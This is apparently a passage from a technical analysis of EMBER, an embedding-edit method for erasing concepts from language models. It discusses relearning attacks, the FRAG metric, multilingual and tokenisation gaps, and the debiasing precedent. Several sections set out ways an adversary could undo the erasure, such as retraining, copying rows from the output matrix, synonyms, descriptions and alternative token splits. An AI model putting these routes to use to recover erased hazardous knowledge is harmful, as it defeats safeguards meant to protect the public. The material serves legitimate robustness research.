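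Their full results are also consistent with another explanation. On cyber, sharpness-aware minimisation combined with MLP Breaking and CIR reduced post-attack accuracy to 28.5%, lower than MCU did. Sharpness-aware minimisation hardly helped RMU, which agrees with what Suslik and colleagues found.

The theory fits RMU well. RMU pulls every concept vector towards the same arbitrary point, so much of its change is common to all text about the concept, and almost any retraining paragraph can help reverse it. It is less clear whether the theory fits EMBER. EMBER's directions belong to a small group of tokens, so they are minor in the vocabulary as a whole, but they may be more prominent in text that uses those tokens constantly. The simplified model also assumes small changes to the weights, and a strong EMBER edit makes large ones. Measuring the original variance along each EMBER direction, and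 then the recovery ratio after retraining, would show whether the theory extends to embeddings.

### Distance in weight space

Siddiqui and colleagues argued in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) that an unlearned model resists relearning better when its weights are farther from the original ones. This resembles the step-size explanation, since weights that have farther to move should take longer to return. The usual measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes.

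Chen and colleagues tested this measure and found it unreliable. On the larger Llama model, selective pruning moved the weights about 127 times as far as negative preference optimisation did, yet more of the forgotten text came back. Random damage can also move a model a long way and ruin it without unlearning anything in particular. Their alternative, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), takes account of where the changes are:

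$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal F,D)-\cos(\mathcal R,D)$$

$D$ holds the squared change to each weight. $\mathcal F$ is large for weights that matter more on the text to forget, and $\mathcal R$ for weights that matter more on the text to keep. A high score means the edit is concentrated in weights that matter more on the text to forget than on the text to keep.

The researchers ranked 30 unlearned models by distance and by FRAG, then compared each ranking with how much the models regained. A perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1. The correlation was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for FRAG. Without the models made by the researchers' own pruning method, which follows the same principle as FRAG, the figures were −0.10 and −0.74. However, FRAG mainly separates pruning methods from training methods, and it is much worse at ranking training methods against each other.

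Chen and colleagues apply FRAG to attention and MLP weights. If FRAG were extended to E, it would probably give EMBER a high score, because EMBER edits only tokens that occur in the concept sentences and not in the neutral ones. But neither measure depends much on the direction of an edit. Random noise of the same size in the same rows would get almost the same score as EMBER, so by either measure the noise should be about as hard to undo.

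### Words the model can't read

Scores may stay low after retraining partly because the model still can't process the questions. Erased models sometimes responded as if an edited word such as "ghost" or "Hermione" were missing from the prompt. If retraining doesn't repair the embedding row for "Harry", the model will still have trouble processing a question about Harry Potter's middle name, regardless of what information about him remains in its other weights. The model will also learn less from retraining text if it can't process the names in it, which makes the attack weaker.

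Strong edits may also give different tokens similar embeddings. With a concept part of 16% and δ = 50, an edited row points almost exactly opposite to its original concept part. If two tokens share a single feature, with coefficients of the same sign, and the rest of their content is unrelated, their embeddings enter the first layer with a cosine similarity of about 0.98. The model would then need the surrounding words to distinguish "Hogwarts" from "Dumbledore" reliably, and it would struggle to learn different facts about them. If this happens, the retrained model should recover general facts about the series sooner than facts about individual characters.

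Low recovery after relearning can be a sign of general damage to the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained about 27 points of accuracy on hazardous knowledge. Versions whose internal behaviour on ordinary text had changed a great deal regained little, because unlearning had wrecked the model as a whole. EMBER leaves MMLU scores almost unchanged, so it doesn't cause damage this broad, but it could still damage the model's handling of text that contains the edited words. Shankar and colleagues report a similar effect from some training-based methods, where words from the forgotten text spoil the model's answers to harmless questions.

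Unreadable words can't explain everything, because the mean embedding also hides the edited words but erased much less than EMBER did.

Asking about the concept by description would separate the two kinds of failure. For example, a question could ask for the middle name of the boy with a lightning scar who goes to a boarding school for magic, without naming Harry Potter. Researchers would have to check every word of the question and its answer options against the list of edited tokens, since an option such as "Sirius" might be on it. They should also test the unedited model on the same questions, because descriptions can be harder than names. If the edited model does much better on descriptions than on names, its ordinary score understates how much information about the concept it retains. Researchers could start with the existing results by separately scoring the questions that contain no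 edited tokens.

### Removed or out of reach

Most of these explanations are compatible. A strong edit may turn the embedding rows away from the concept, and small training steps may leave them there. The later layers may keep facts about the concept but no longer receive the signal needed to retrieve them. The model would then score poorly on questions that contain the edited words because the knowledge, though still in the model, would be hard to reach.

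Of the five explanations, only the remnant hypothesis requires the embedding edit itself to have removed useful knowledge, and then only the part that E held. It could be true alongside the step-size explanation, because training might be unable to restore that part. It conflicts with the lost-signal explanation only on how much of the concept E held to begin with. Under the explanation based on direct edits, SNMF may delete content when it rewrites values in the MLP layers, or it may just change weights that later training rarely reaches.

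The case that the edit blocks access to knowledge rather than removing it is stronger for EMBER alone, because EMBER leaves every weight outside E unchanged and the evidence suggests that most specific facts are stored in those weights. Combining EMBER with SNMF might remove some knowledge, but that removal would be at least partly due to SNMF.

Retraining scores for the two control edits would help narrow this down. The predictions below are for the share of lost accuracy that retraining restores, assuming the noise is as large as EMBER's edit.

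| Explanation | After the mean embedding | After random noise |
|---|---|---|
| A remnant in E | No more returns than after EMBER | More returns |
| An edit too large to undo | More returns, because the change is smaller | About as much returns |
| Direct edits resist training | About as much returns | About as much returns |
| Unreadable words | About as much returns | About as much returns |

The lost-signal explanation makes no prediction of its own here, because both controls also block the signal and leave the later layers unchanged.

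## What an embedding edit does not reach

EMBER affects a model's answer only if the text contains an edited token. Someone may therefore be able to recover the erased knowledge without retraining the model, by using a foreign name, a synonym or a description that contains none of those tokens. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge several such limits but, apart from some early trials with the output matrix, did not test them, so most of these limits are inferred from how the method works.

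### Other languages

Suslik and colleagues took all their sentences from English Wikipedia. They expect that an edit to English tokens would leave the concept accessible through other languages, but they did not test this.

The edit is tied to tokens rather than to a language. The German and Spanish translations of Harry Potter also call the school "Hogwarts", so a question in German could still use the edited row. The French translation calls it "Poudlard", and Russian uses a different alphabet, so questions in those languages would mostly use rows that EMBER did not edit.

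Whether an English edit can be extended to other languages depends on how the model arranges its embeddings. In *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023) compared the input embeddings of two multilingual models of similar size, XLM-R-XL and mT5-XL. They sorted tokens into categories, mostly writing systems such as Latin or Cyrillic, and looked at which tokens lay close together.

| | XLM-R-XL | mT5-XL |
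|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear classifier at predicting a token's category | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| Average number of categories among a token's 50 nearest neighbours | 1.64 | 7.61 |
| Some of the nearest neighbours of "Nike" | Adidas, Sony, Samsung | Adidas, and "Nike" in Japanese, Arabic and Korean |

In mT5, a token's neighbours are often translations of it. In XLM-R, they tend to be related words in the same language. (The counts say little about pairs such as English and French, which share a writing system.)

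EMBER changes only the embedding rows on its list, so its edit wouldn't reach the translations of those tokens in mT5 or XLM-R. In a model like mT5, the direction that EMBER finds in English tokens is probably also present in the embeddings of their translations, and a developer could subtract it from those rows too. Otherwise, close substitutes for the edited rows would remain in the table. A model like XLM-R would probably need separate features for each language. Suslik and colleagues suggest drawing the concept set from Wikipedia pages in several languages, which could help with both kinds of model.

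Wen-Yi and Mimno did not study Gemma or Llama, and they could not explain why the two models they did study differ. An MLP edit might erase some of what the embedding edit misses in other languages if the middle layers represent a concept in much the same way in every language, but the EMBER experiments provide no evidence on this. Translating the test questions would be a simple check, but researchers would have to compare the erased model with the unedited one in each language, because a small model may know less about golf in Russian even before the edit.

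### Other words and spellings

Users can also avoid the edited tokens in English, for example by calling uranium "element 92" or using a slang name for heroin. EMBER takes its tokens from 300 Wikipedia sentences, so it probably catches the synonyms that encyclopedias use but misses many that people use in conversation.

Some test questions may already avoid the edit in this way. One COVID-19 question asks for the subgenus of SARS-CoV-2 without naming the disease. If EMBER did not edit the tokens in "SARS-CoV-2", the model would process this question normally. Such questions could account for part of the accuracy that remains after EMBER alone.

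Descriptions are harder to handle than synonyms because they consist mostly of ordinary words. EMBER does not edit words that appear in the neutral sentences, because editing them would damage unrelated conversations. Combining EMBER with an MLP method should help. The MLP edit acts on the vectors that the layers compute, so it can take effect whenever a description produces the same vectors as the name. This expected benefit is also an inference, since Suslik and colleagues report no separate results for descriptions.

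An embedding edit can also miss variants of a word that differ only in capitalization or spacing. Tokenizers generally treat "Hogwarts", "hogwarts" and "HOGWARTS" as different strings, and a word often has a different token when a space precedes it. Names rarely appear in lower case on Wikipedia, so EMBER may miss those tokens. But people often type names in lower case, and could get around the edit by accident. A developer could easily reduce this problem by adding the variants to the list of rows to edit.

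The same string can be split into tokens in more than one way. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tokens Remember* that 38.6% of alternative tokenisations recovered a model's earlier answer after localised edits. They tested six techniques (MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT, PRUNE, CoME and LTU), none of which edits the embeddings, so the figure doesn't measure how well EMBER would resist this. An embedding edit could be more vulnerable than these techniques, because a different split may not use the edited row. The problem mainly concerns models with public weights, since a company that runs its own model also controls the tokenizer.

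### The copy in the output matrix

Suslik and colleagues leave U unedited because changing it affects the scores at every step, and even small changes badly damaged the generated text. In a model with tied embeddings, U therefore keeps the original rows of E. The researchers acknowledge that an adversary could copy these rows back into E. If the model had been edited with EMBER alone, this would restore the original model exactly. If it had been edited with both EMBER and an MLP method, only the MLP edit would remain, and that edit is often milder than the one the same method makes by itself. The combination could therefore be weaker against this attack than the MLP method alone.

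In standard retraining, Gemma regained about 17 points after RMU with EMBER, so their claim that it showed no evidence of concept recovery overstates the result. The retraining test also offers only limited reassurance, because retraining doesn't copy rows from one table to another.

The weakness hardly matters for Gemma, because anyone can download the original model. It would matter to a developer who erased a concept before first releasing a model. That developer would also have to ship two embedding tables instead of one, which would make a model like Gemma-2-2B almost a quarter larger.

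Suslik and colleagues say most modern language models have separate tables, so the concern doesn't apply to them. This is broadly true of large models but not of small ones. The table draws on *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *Ministral 3* (2026), work by Lopardo and colleagues, and a list of open models in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026).

| Model family | One shared table | Two separate tables |
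|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and larger |
| Ministral 3 | 3B | 8B, 14B |
| SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 | 135M to 3B | |
| Granite 3.1 | 8B | |
| OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | | all sizes |

Tying helps small models most, because the tables make up more of their weights. Lopardo and colleagues give the example of Pythia, a family that keeps the tables separate at every size. The tables hold 73.4% of the parameters in its 70-million-parameter model, but only 9.2% in its 2.8-billion-parameter model. Granite's 8B model shows that size is only a rough guide.

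Models of up to about 4 billion parameters often have tied embeddings, though these examples aren't a complete survey and can't show what most models do.

Separate tables may not remove the weakness completely. In the untied OLMo-1B model, Lopardo and colleagues found almost no direct similarity between a token's rows in the two tables (an average cosine similarity of 0.012). Copying U into E would therefore fail. But the similarity rose to 0.574 after they fitted a linear map from E to U, so an intact U may still hold partial information about an edited row's original values. Nobody seems to have tested whether this is enough to restore an erased concept.

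### Narrow and rare concepts

EMBER found features for all 18 concepts, but all 18 are well known. The method has at least two requirements that narrow or rare concepts may not meet.

An embedding edit needs text about the concept. The experiments used 300 sentences per concept, and a private person or an obscure chemical may not have that many written about them.

A concept also needs a large enough group of related tokens. EMBER's 1% limit makes every feature cover the same number of tokens, which would be 40 if the 600 sentences contain 4,000 different tokens. A concept with only five distinctive tokens would then share its feature with 35 other tokens. The feature might fail the ratio test, or the language model that describes it might reject it as a mixture of subjects. The problem is worse for names that split into several common tokens, because such names may not have even five distinctive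 tokens.

If no feature passes, EMBER has nothing to subtract. The developer would notice this immediately, whereas an erasure that is too weak shows up only in testing. But finding no feature doesn't prove that the embeddings contain nothing about the concept. The ready-made autoencoder had no usable feature for Golf or Heroin, although EMBER found at least one for each.

Researchers could look for the point where the method stops working by trying it on increasingly obscure concepts, such as novels with fewer and fewer readers.

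### The precedent of debiased word embeddings

Researchers had already tried to remove unwanted information from embeddings by subtracting a direction. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word2vec, a set of word vectors trained on Google News. Adding and subtracting these vectors can solve analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". The same arithmetic produced the analogy in the paper's title.

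They used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction $g$, scaled to length 1. They then removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and left words such as "queen" and "mother" alone:

$$w\leftarrow w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

This is essentially what EMBER does with a single feature at δ = 1.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that much of the gender bias remained after the edit. They used a standard algorithm to sort the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as measured in the original vectors, into two clusters. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would score about 50% on either test.

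| Test | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the words' original gender bias | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier predicts the original gender bias | 98.3% | 88.9% |

After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because removing one direction $g$ barely changes the similarity between two words. For vectors $u$ and $v$, the inner product falls by $(u\cdot g)(v\cdot g)$. If both vectors have a gender component of 0.2, it falls by 0.04.

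Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that bias could also appear in associations between neutral words, which they called indirect bias. In their example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". But according to Gonen and Goldberg, Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't measure how much indirect bias remained after debiasing.

The same geometry applies to EMBER. Suppose that two token embeddings have length 1, a cosine similarity of $s$, and the same component $c$ along a single concept direction. If the factorisation measures that component exactly, their similarity after the edit is

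$$s'=\frac{s+(\delta^2-2\delta)\,c^2}{1+(\delta^2-2\delta)\,c^2}$$

The next table uses an invented starting similarity of 0.30 and a concept component of 0.16, the rough estimate for Gemma.

| δ | Similarity of the two edited tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

At δ = 1, edited tokens such as "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore" are almost as similar to each other as before, as in the debiased vectors. At δ = 2, the edit is a reflection and doesn't change their similarity. A strong edit moves them closer together. It would also move them away from unedited words such as "castle", but someone inspecting the table could easily see that the two belong to the same group.

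Gonen and Goldberg's main criticism was that the gender direction can measure a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it. The same is probably true of concept directions, especially since EMBER describes the average Gemma token with a single feature.

Their results don't show that EMBER fails, though. The debiasing methods they criticised used the same gender direction to remove bias and to measure it, so a good score was almost guaranteed. Suslik and colleagues use a much more independent test, measuring success by the model's answers to questions. The information to be removed is also different. A word's neighbours can reveal whether it has a male or female bias, but a model can't work out who founded Hogwarts just from knowing that Hogwarts and Dumbledore belong together.

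Gonen and Goldberg trained their classifier on the debiased vectors, whereas the later layers of an erased model were trained on the original embeddings and may be unable to use the information about the concept that remains in the edited ones. Retraining lets those layers adapt, so the classifier result is more relevant to whether the model can relearn the concept than to its accuracy right after erasure.

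Suslik and colleagues don't report a classifier test on the edited embeddings. Distinguishing edited tokens from unedited ones would be too easy, because a classifier could detect a strong edit without learning anything about the concept. A better test would be to train a classifier to tell Harry Potter's characters from its places, first using the original embeddings and then the edited ones. If it did equally well on both, the edited embeddings would still contain that distinction.
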